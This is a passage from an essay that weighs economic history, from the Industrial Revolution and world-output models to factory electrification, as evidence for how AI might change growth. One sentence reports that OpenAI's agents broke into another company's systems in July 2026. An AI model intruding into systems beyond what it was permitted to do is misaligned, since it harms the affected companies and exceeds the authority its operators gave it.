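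Productivity began to grow around 1600, almost a century before the Glorious Revolution, which also counts against the simplest institutional explanation. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at earlier changes such as the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and foreign trade. The reforms of 1688 may still have helped sustain growth. Historians cannot agree on the cause even with hindsight, so people at the time could hardly have used it to make a forecast.

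Someone who knew that the transition was inevitable still would not have known when to expect it. In Hansen and Prescott's model, the timing depends on how far the landless method is from being profitable and how fast it is improving, and nobody was measuring either. *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events* (Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk, 2020) applies the model to data from 1245 to 1845 to study the timing in England. It uses data from after the transition, which a forecaster in 1700 did not have.

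Even some of the best economists of the time misread the transition as they lived through it. Allen (2009) points out in *Engels' pause* that Malthus, David Ricardo and Karl Marx all believed real wages would stay constant as capitalism developed. Malthus and Ricardo thought population growth would cancel out any gain, and Malthus in particular had an excellent theory of the era that was ending. Marx thought machines would keep down the demand for workers, but when he published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, British wages had been rising for more than 20 years.

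Erdil's rule that signs of a transition appear less than half an economic doubling time ahead is hard to apply here. British output grew by about 1.1 per cent a year in the 120 years after 1700, so half a doubling time was about 30 years. Coal use and productivity had been growing for much longer than that before 1760, and we count them as early signs only because we know what followed.

### Who gained, and when

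Friedrich Engels described the misery of English factory workers in 1845, after decades of rising output. Allen named the delay in wages after him. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. His annual growth rates show when the gap opened and closed:

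| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 per cent to about half. Allen attributes the shift to new technology, which raised the demand for capital and therefore its return. Owners reinvested their profits, but it took decades to build up enough capital for wages to keep pace with output.

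Bouscasse and colleagues instead argue that rapid population growth still held wages down through the Malthusian mechanism. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds that labour's share of income changed little and that there was only modest productivity growth to pass on to workers. Wages rose about as fast as productivity when adjusted for the prices of what workers produced, but more slowly when adjusted for the prices of what they bought. ITIF (2020), a think tank that promotes new technology, uses an earlier version of his paper to argue that workers did not miss out on much. In those figures, real wages rose by 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by 16 per cent. But that period ends before output per worker had grown much, so it leaves out some of the years that matter most to Allen's argument.

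These explanations have different implications for AI. If Allen is right, a technology can enrich the owners of capital for two generations before most workers benefit. If population growth caused the pause, the pause is a poor precedent for automation in countries whose populations hardly grow. In *Unreal wages* (2019), however, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used the pay of workers hired by the year, and concluded that estimates based on day wages understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. They attribute much of the long-run growth to an "industrious revolution", in which people worked more days. A family that earns more by working more days is better off, but by less than the increase in its income, because it has less time off.

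Industrialisation affected more than wages. Life expectancy at birth in England and Wales was about 41 years in both the 1810s and the 1860s, according to the Bank of England presentation. In the 1860s it was 33 in the large towns and 46.5 in the countryside, and people were moving to the towns. Manchester grew from 75,000 inhabitants in 1801 to 351,000 in 1871. Some workers never recovered what they had lost. The number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from about 240,000 in 1820 to about 43,000 in 1850, as power looms destroyed most of their trade.

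Landowners, who had been at the top of the old order, did better. Their share of national income shrank as industry grew, but rents still rose slowly, and the great families kept their estates and much of their political power through most of the nineteenth century.

The change was much harsher between countries. Galor and Weil note that before 1800 living standards differed little between countries compared with today. *From Stagnation to Growth* (Galor, 2004) treats the "great divergence" that followed as part of the same problem as the take-off itself. A country whose income grows by 1 per cent a year is 2.7 times as rich after a century, while a stagnant neighbour is no richer. The historian Paul Bairoch estimated that China and India together made over half of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and about 8 per cent in 1900, while Britain's share rose from about 2 per cent to over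 18 per cent.

Military power shifted sooner than these averages suggest. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor told a British embassy that China had no need of British manufactures. In 1842, after a war in which the British used steam-powered warships on Chinese rivers, China had to open five ports and give up Hong Kong. Both events fell within a single lifetime, during decades when the English labourer noticed little change.

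### What gradual progress in AI can and cannot show

British output per worker grew by well under 1 per cent a year from 1760 to 1830, with no jump, even though the transition to a new growth regime was already under way. Growth in Song China probably looked much the same, but later faded. Smooth progress in AI is therefore not, by itself, evidence for or against a transition.

Telling the two apart requires looking at the mechanism. If AI resembles Galor and Weil's model, we need to measure whether better AI speeds up AI research enough for the feedback to dominate. If it resembles Hansen and Prescott's, we need to compare the cost of doing a job with and without people. A company has no reason to use an AI system that costs twice as much as an employee for the same work, but a strong reason to use one that costs half as much. Adoption in that job could therefore be sudden even if engineers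 reduce the cost at a steady rate. A sudden change in the whole economy would also require AI to become cheaper than people in many jobs at about the same time, as in Hanson's picture of the flooded plateau.

R Street's essay suggests that if AI turns out like the First Industrial Revolution, limited regulation, strong universities, markets and the rule of law may be enough to manage it. That is plausible for a country in Britain's position, but it would have been poor advice for China in 1793. Even for Britain, it overlooks the harm to weavers and the low life expectancy in large towns.

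The eventual recovery of wages is also a weaker precedent for AI than it seems. In Allen's account, wages caught up because each new mill and railway needed workers, so more capital meant more demand for labour. Industry still needed that labour even after it had found a way to do without much of the land it once used. If AI lets companies do without most labour, building more capital need not raise wages.

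## World output since prehistory: separate phases or one accelerating curve

The British figures show growth speeding up in one country over two centuries. Hanson and Erdil's claim about separate phases covers the whole human past, so testing it would require a record of everything people have produced since the Stone Age. No such record exists, but economists have pieced together a substitute, which supporters of a single accelerating curve also use.

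### Where the numbers come from

DeLong compiled the best-known series in 1998, using ordinary estimates of world output for the last century or two. For earlier dates he multiplied population estimates by income per person, which he inferred from the rate of population growth. Incomes stayed near subsistence for most of history, so a rough income figure adds little error. But the older part of the series is essentially population estimates converted into output, and from 10,000 BC onwards many of those estimates come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, which Guinnane found to contain guesswork.

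Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took most of his 54 data points from DeLong. For the time before 10,000 BC, he instead used two estimates from a study of human genetics, which put the population at about 10,000 in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. Nearly all the series' information about foragers comes from these two numbers. If the population rose from 10,000 to about 4 million by 10,000 BC, it doubled between eight and nine times, or about once every 230,000 years. Hanson's models give doubling times of 224,000 and 230,000 years, so fitting a curve added almost nothing to the guesses. Erdil notes that the foraging phase may have been only a tenth as long, which would make the doubling time much shorter. Early populations may also have grown only because people spread to new continents, not because they got better at feeding themselves.

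David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, avoided some of these problems by starting later. The series in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) begins in 10,000 BC with world output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people producing $400 each a year, a standard figure for subsistence. The next data point is 5,000 years later.

### Hanson's growth modes

A quantity that grows exponentially has a fixed doubling time. Hanson describes world output as the sum of several such quantities, which he calls growth modes:

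Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Here *Y* is output, *t* is time, each *T* is the doubling time of one mode, and each *c* is that mode's starting size. A fast mode can go unnoticed for a long time. If farming starts at a thousandth of the size of foraging and doubles every 900 years, while foraging hardly grows, farming needs about ten doublings, or 9,000 years, to catch up. Over the next few doublings it becomes nearly the whole economy, and total output then grows at farming's rate.

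Hanson needed four modes for a good fit, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious meaning. He thinks it appears only because a plain sum cannot make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With *a* = 1 this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the change more sudden, and an *a* near zero makes it very gradual. The growth rate of the combination is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When a new mode is only a hundredth the size of the old one, it gets about 0.002 per cent of the weight with *a* = 2.4, Hanson's estimate for farming, which is too little to notice in the total. With *a* = 0.094, his estimate for industry, it gets 39 per cent. Hanson interprets the difference to mean that farming competed with hunting for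 land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

This version needs only three modes. For comparison, Hanson adds an earlier mode, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years from 550 million BC.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it began to dominate | Growth in output due to the mode | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 480-fold (8.9 doublings) | About 150-fold |
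| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 190-fold (7.6 doublings) | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | Over 590-fold so far (9.2 doublings) | About 140-fold |

The last row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson explains that in 2000 the economy was still in the middle of a slow transition, doubling about every 15 years and speeding up. His prediction that it would keep speeding up failed. If the old and new modes had equal weight in 2020, output should by then have been growing by about 5.5 per cent a year. Roodman's figures show output doubling between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7 per cent a year. The plain sum, in which industry doubles every 15 years, came closer to that rate.

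Both versions fit the past very well, with average errors that Hanson puts at 1.8 and 1.7 per cent. The best single accelerating curve he tried had an average error of 10 per cent and would have reached infinity in 2004. But each version has eight adjustable numbers, far more than the single curve, and a model with more adjustable numbers can nearly always fit the 54 data points more closely.

### A new mode that doubles in weeks

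Hanson then supposes that another mode follows and speeds up growth by as much as one of the earlier modes did. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The estimate is not as precise as it looks. The same method applied to the plain sum gives anything from under three weeks to four years, because that model includes the smaller speed-ups on either side of the unexplained mode. One of the three speed-ups behind the precise estimate also comes from comparing human output with the size of animals' brains, which Hanson admits are not obviously comparable. His summaries changed too. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 post to a mailing list, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. By December 2000, the abstract of his later version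 said only that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of "days, not years".

Hanson's dates for the transition vary even more. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, his preferred model puts the next mode in 1976 or 1996. Counting doublings differently gives 2067 or 2075, and the plain sum gives dates between 1963 and 2162. Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The plain sum forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred model forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of industry 40 years too late, so he trusts his growth rates more than his dates. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since most people who heard it will die before it can be checked.

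Hanson's account of how a new mode takes over is more useful than his numbers. Many things, such as newly popular products, grow faster than the economy at first, but nearly all of them slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy enough for everything else to speed up to its pace. If so, the next mode should already exist as something small that is growing at the future rate. Hanson's past example is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. His candidate for the future was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades.

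### Erdil's odds

In an early 2022 Metaculus essay, Erdil uses Hanson's figures to ask how soon the industrial phase is likely to end. He measures phases in doublings of output instead of years, because the number of doublings seems to have been similar each time. He uses 8.9 doublings for foraging, 7.5 for farming (one figure from each of Hanson's models, though the difference is trivial) and about 10 so far for industry.

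He assumes that a phase has the same chance of ending in each doubling, but that nobody knows what this chance is. He starts with a standard prior (a probability assigned before looking at the data) that favours no particular value, and updates it on the three phases. The probability that the industrial phase lasts at least *d* more doublings is then

(26.4 / (26.4 + d))²

where 26.4 is the total number of doublings so far, 8.9 + 7.5 + 10, and the power is 2 because two phases have ended. For *d* = 2 this gives 86 per cent, so there is a 14 per cent chance that the phase ends within two doublings, or about 40 years at the current pace.

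Erdil also gives a median of about 7 more doublings, or 140 years, from a simpler calculation. One phase ending per 10 doublings suggests a 10 per cent chance that the current phase ends in each doubling, which gives it slightly worse than even odds of surviving seven more. The formula above gives a median of about 11 doublings, or 220 years. Erdil also tried a distribution in which very long phases are much more common. Applied to the same three phases, it gives a median of roughly 175 more doublings, which would multiply world output by more than the number of atoms in the Earth. He sensibly prefers the first distribution, but he bases this on physical limits rather than on the history of growth.

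He thought that looking directly at AI would suggest a transition in two to five doublings. But raising the probability of a transition within two doublings from 14 to 50 per cent would require evidence about six times as likely if a transition were that close as if it were not. He judged that the evidence from AI fell far short of that. If a transition did come within about a century, he put the chance that AI would cause it at 65 per cent, because AI research was the only fast-growing activity he could imagine taking over the economy. The remaining 35 per cent was mostly for technologies nobody can foresee. He added that any other cause would probably lead to AGI soon afterwards, since an economy growing ten times as fast would also develop AI much faster.

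AI has changed a great deal since 2022, when no coding agent could work for hours on its own, let alone break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. The year 2045 is little more than one doubling after the essay. Replacing remote workers is not the same as a new phase of growth, but it is hard to see how Erdil could hold both this view and his old median.

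A factor of six no longer looks demanding. Nobody can calculate the true factor, because it depends on how often AI would get this good in worlds where the economy then carries on as before for generations. Such worlds are possible, for instance if the last tasks that need people are much harder to automate than the rest. World output still grew by only about 3 per cent in 2025, as Erdil's rule about early signs would lead us to expect whether or not a transition is 15 years away.

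### One accelerating curve

The rival view explains growth without separate phases. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer combined the Malthusian model with an assumption that Galor and Weil later also used, that a larger population produces more ideas. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population, and the population's growth rate is then proportional to its own size.

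Kremer tested his model on places that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World, which had started with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the whole population had died out. The model predicts this order, but there are only five cases, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals people could domesticate.

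A general form of the idea, for output *Y*, is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

The left side is how much output grows in a year. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives the growth rate, aY^b. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is always *a*, and growth is exponential. If *b* is above zero, the growth rate rises as output rises. Kremer's model has *b* = 1, and Roodman estimates about 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC.

Solving the equation shows that output takes this long to double from *Y*:

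(1 − 2^(−b)) / (a·b·Y^b)

Each doubling of *Y* takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before, or 0.68 times as long for *b* = 0.55. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 68, then 47, then 32, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings take about 315 years in total, so the equation makes output infinite after that. The time left before output becomes infinite is always 1/(*b* × the current growth rate). With *b* = 0.5 and growth of 1 per cent a year, this is 200 years, the figure in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*.

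Roodman shows that accelerating growth is less exotic than it looks. Imagine an economy with one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. After a generation of investment there are two units of each. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 9, to 36, compared with fourfold growth in the first generation. Growth does not accelerate this way in standard models, mainly because technology is assumed to improve at a fixed rate whatever the economy does.

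### Ripples, a surge and a slowdown

Roodman plots world output against the time remaining before 2047 on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten, and the points lie close to a straight line. The rises of farming and industry appear as small departures from that line, which he calls "gentle ripples".

He also built a version of the equation with random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, and ran it thousands of times from 10,000 BC. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. Output eventually became infinite in nearly all of them, and in half of them it did so by 1527. When he started the simulations from 2019 instead, the median date of infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

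Roodman then tested whether the Industrial Revolution was an ordinary fluctuation. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and used it to simulate output up to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. When he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, actual output was again above the 90th percentile, even though the data now included the earlier surge. From 1990 onwards, output was surprisingly low four times in a row. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. These results from the best single-curve model strongly support the phase view, because a new phase would look like growth that is too fast for the curve during a transition and too steady afterwards.

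The slowdown in growth is the main departure from the single curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and predicted, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, and the population is now a little over 8 billion. Output growth has slowed less, but Roodman's curve projects that output will double between 2019 and 2028, and by 2025 it had risen by only about a fifth.

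Scott Alexander's *1960*, on Slate Star Codex, is the most vivid presentation of the single curve. It argues that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would have predicted infinite output around the early twenty-first century, as would economists in most later eras, until the trend failed around 1960. This overstates how regular the past was. In Roodman's simulations, output exploded by 3000 BC in one history and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others, so the Egyptian could easily have been wrong by thousands of years.

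The usual explanation for the slowdown is the fall in births that Galor and Weil describe, after which rising output no longer increased the number of inventors at the old rate. If that fully explains the slowdown, machines that can invent might restore the old acceleration. Hanson's account of separate phases does not need this explanation, because it predicts steady growth between transitions. But his preferred model did not predict the slowdown either, because it predicted that growth would keep accelerating.

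### Garfinkel's doubts about both

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, asked whether anyone could tell these two readings apart. He found very little evidence that growth before the Industrial Revolution followed an accelerating curve. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted Kremer's own data up to 1700, his estimate of *b* lay somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, and values that would produce an explosion, so the data do not rule out either exponential growth or acceleration.

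A calculation by Christiano, in the discussion below Garfinkel's post, shows that an error of a factor of two in one ancient population figure is enough to remove most of the apparent acceleration. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at that rate since 10,000 BC, it would have increased about 13,000-fold before AD 1. The usual estimates put the increase at about 40-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same reasoning gives a 100-fold increase before AD 1, which is not so far from the usual estimates.

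Garfinkel also looked at archaeologists' population estimates based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. In several regions these show a surge within a particular millennium, around the time intensive farming began there. This fits separate transitions better than a smooth curve, but he thinks there is about a one in three chance that such data cannot help decide between the two.

He doesn't think the evidence supports Hanson's neat exponentials either. His best guess is that growth in each earlier era was irregular and followed no simple formula, but had a rough upper limit on its speed. Foragers were limited because they could not accumulate buildings and herds, and farming societies because they depended on muscle, wind and wood for energy. Even the surge between 1500 and 1800 may partly reflect a one-off event, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas.

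Christiano replies that a list of differences between farming and industrial societies does not explain a sudden change unless something made them all arise together. If they arose at different times, growth would have sped up gradually. He also thinks three exponentials fit the figures since 1500 terribly, and those are the best figures available. He accepts that farming may have caused a real jump, because people can steadily increase the food they grow but not the food they find. He seems right to treat the two transitions differently, since the case for a distinct phase is stronger for farming than for industry, even though the figures for the farming transition are worse.

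Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *b* equals 1, as in Kremer's model, even though any value above zero leads to infinite output. But he conceded that growth may well speed up in episodes, and that all the episodes may already have happened.

### What follows if output cannot be infinite

Nobody in this dispute expects infinite output. Roodman takes his equation's prediction of it as a sign that the equation leaves out something that eventually matters. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, his simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the date of the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Roodman quotes their view that a singularity in such a model marks an abrupt change of regime, similar to a phase transition in physics, so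 a single accelerating curve may still end in a phase transition.

Forecasts differ less than one might expect between the reading of history as separate phases and the reading of it as one accelerating curve. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that explosive growth this century is plausible on either reading. Roodman adds that Hanson's pattern of separate phases, if it continued, would also lead to something like infinity, because a phase in which output doubles in weeks would soon give way to one in which it doubles in seconds. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* makes a weaker argument that relies on neither reading: growth has sped up greatly over history, and people who do not understand why should give some probability to its doing so again.

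That weaker argument survives nearly all of Garfinkel's criticism, but it supports only "some probability", with no date or growth rate. It is also compatible with Garfinkel's suggestion that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, in which case past growth would be no guide to what AI will do.

### Lists of milestones

Some writers extend the accelerating curve far beyond economics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), plotted the great events of cosmic, biological and human history against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed one of Kurzweil's lists, which the forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled. It runs from the origin of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, but Korotayev shows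 that it is hyperbolic and that a very simple formula fits it almost perfectly:

events per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here *t* is the calendar year. The formula gives about one great event per century in 1829 and about one per thousand years in AD 29. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had independently made a similar list of events, which he called phase transitions, and a similar formula fits his list with a singularity in 2027.

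Critics of such graphs say that logarithmic axes create the pattern. If a list contains events from a billion years ago, 100 million years ago and so on down to ten years ago, the gap between each event and the next is 90 per cent of the time from the earlier event to the present, so the points form a straight line on two logarithmic axes. Any list with about as many events in each tenfold stretch of time will produce a similar line, and people tend to write such lists because they know more about the recent past and find it more important. A scholar in 1600 might have listed printing, gunpowder and the voyages of Columbus, and found a singularity soon after 1600.

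So the pattern comes from the choice of events, not from the axes. Under Korotayev's formula, each event comes when about half the time between the previous event and 2029 has passed, so an almost perfect fit is unsurprising. It is also unsurprising that the two lists agree on the date, because Modis and Panov both compiled theirs in the early 2000s and could not include later events.

Roodman's graph is less open to this objection, because world output could in principle have been measured, whereas nobody can measure what counts as a great event. But his axes change how history looks. On a metre-wide chart, the years from 1760 to 1900 take up 12 millimetres with an ordinary time axis and about 110 millimetres with his. Stretching the period makes the rise look gentler, and a logarithmic scale for output makes even a twofold error look small. His test on the 1820 figure is much better evidence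 than the straight line.

Korotayev interprets the singularity as an inflection point that begins a long slowdown in the pace of change, not as an explosion. He is probably right about world population, whose growth rate has fallen since the 1960s. His lists cannot support the same conclusion about technology. If the curve comes from the way people choose events, the date at which it becomes infinite simply marks roughly when the authors were writing, not an explosion or an inflection.

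### Choosing a reference class

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how to use such evidence in 2008 on their shared blog. Hanson favoured the outside view, which means predicting a case from how similar cases turned out. For example, students usually predict when they will finish a thesis more accurately by asking how long other students took than by adding up the work they have left. For AI, Hanson used the earlier changes of growth mode as the similar cases. He did not expect a single AI project to take over the world, because many regions eventually joined in farming and industry and no single village or firm ended up owning the new economy.

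Yudkowsky answered that the outside view works for predicting when theses will be finished because the same kinds of causes delay all of them. When the causes change, he said, people who try to use it end up arguing about which past cases are similar. He thought the origin of life and the evolution of human brains resembled AI more closely than farming did, and that those cases suggest a much more lopsided outcome, such as chimpanzees getting no share of the human economy.

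*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* compares predicting future growth from past growth to a problem that the economist Robert Lucas pointed out in the 1970s. Past data showed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, but when governments tried to exploit this, people came to expect the inflation and the relationship broke down. All the data on economic growth come from a world in which human brains did the inventing, and the pattern may likewise not hold once something else does it.

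Hanson replied that causal theories need a record of success too. Economists have applied their ideas about growth to many ordinary cases and have seen where they fail, whereas nobody had tested Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving minds. Both criticisms seem right. Yudkowsky shows that choosing a reference class already assumes much of the answer, and Hanson shows that a causal story is very hard to check without a reference class. Roodman, in his comments on Garfinkel's post, doubts that the two methods are sharply distinct. Phases and the single curve are both outside views of the same data, and a forecast based on colonies of bacteria would also be an outside view.

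Even agreement on the class would leave the average length of a phase very uncertain. Suppose that Hanson's figures are exact and that every phase of growth has the same constant chance of ending in each doubling. At 95 per cent confidence, phases of 8.9 and 7.5 doublings are then compatible with a true average anywhere between 3 and 68 doublings, or between 60 and 1,400 years at today's pace. Counting the 16 doublings of animal brain size as a third phase narrows the range only to between about 4 and 52 doublings.

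## Electricity and the view that AI is a normal technology

If the industrial era could last for centuries more, as those figures allow, AI may be just one of the technologies people invent during it. The usual comparison is with electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology because people use it across most of the economy and it prompts further inventions. Electricity changed factories, homes and cities without starting a new growth mode. The economist Charles Jones points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, with surprisingly little lasting change in that rate as electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers arrived.

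The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades, because people and institutions have to adapt first. A normal technology can still have large effects, and they count electricity as one. Much of the support for this view comes from the history of factories. The economic historian Paul David used that history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had until then done so little for measured productivity.

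### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In most nineteenth-century factories, one steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how every shaft turned all day, however few machines were in use, and how one breakdown could stop the whole factory. According to estimates from the time, turning the shafts used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

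American factories probably first used electric motors in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts.

The figures below come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, published a year earlier. The first two columns give shares of the power that drove factory machines, and the last two are indexes with 1879 set to 100.

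| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 78% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors grew from a twentieth of factory power to more than half. Output per hour rose by only 28 per cent over that period, and output per unit of capital fell. Over the next decade, output per hour rose by 72 per cent. Factories in 1929 made 64 per cent more than in 1919, with 8 per cent more capital and slightly fewer hours of work.

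### Why the gains came so late

A factory that switched to group motors typically cut its coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel was about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making goods, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of that cost, even at the top of both ranges.

The larger gains came from changes that motors made possible. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building and put up lighter, cheaper factories. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from firms that had switched to electric power. Their output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

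So engineers knew about these gains two decades before they showed up in national figures. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a steam factory costs $90 to run for each batch of goods, an electric one costs $75, and a new building of either kind adds $20 a batch. A firm that needs a new factory will choose electricity, at $95 instead of $110. A firm that already has a steam factory will keep it, because $90 is less than $95.

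Around the time of the First World War, regional power companies replaced many small local ones and charged much less in real terms. The boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new factories. Habit also slowed adoption. Some engineers still defended group motors in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept using an electric motor to turn its old shafts until 1962.

David and Wright measure the result by total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a shared cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

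There were other shared causes besides electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier and tried harder to keep their workers. They could also hire from a growing number of high-school graduates, who learned new routines quickly.

Britain helps test how much electricity could do by itself. It electrified its factories later than the United States, but then so quickly that it had caught up by the end of the 1930s. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937, a far smaller improvement than the American one. David and Wright think this was partly because British apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. Two countries are too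 few to prove this explanation, but the comparison shows that a technology can spread fast and still have a modest effect.

They also looked at computers, which by the late 1980s had spread about as far through the American economy as electric motors had through its factories around 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed in them. But they warned that the comparison did not show that productivity had to surge, or when it would. Some sceptics doubted that the two technologies had much in common, and *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* tries to answer them with more evidence. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again about a decade later.

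### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who expect AI to change everything soon are conflating several processes that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as a better way to train a language model. Companies then turn the methods into products, and other people change how they work to use those products. A laboratory can make a great advance in months, but a hospital may need years to find out whether the resulting product is safe.

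"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a hospital software company, reported good results from its own tests. When outside researchers checked the program at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its success came from detecting what doctors already suspected. People often find mistakes like this only once a system is in use, which gives careful professions a good reason to adopt AI slowly.

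Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying a product from depending on it. They cite a survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect more jobs to consist of telling it what to do and checking the results, much as a crane driver controls a machine stronger than any human.

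That last expectation seems the weakest part of their case. A crane is useless without a driver, but an AI system that needed no supervisor would be cheaper than one that did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and the law to favour supervised systems because unsupervised ones will fail too often, which is reasonable for as long as they do.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not compare every possible AI to electricity, but they hold that strong AGI is not close and that slow adoption would leave time to prepare for it.

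### Print and markets as the precedent

Electricity may also be the wrong ordinary technology to compare AI with. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. The price of copper, for example, compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, so a buyer can respond to a shortage without knowing its cause. A language model likewise compresses a vast amount of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

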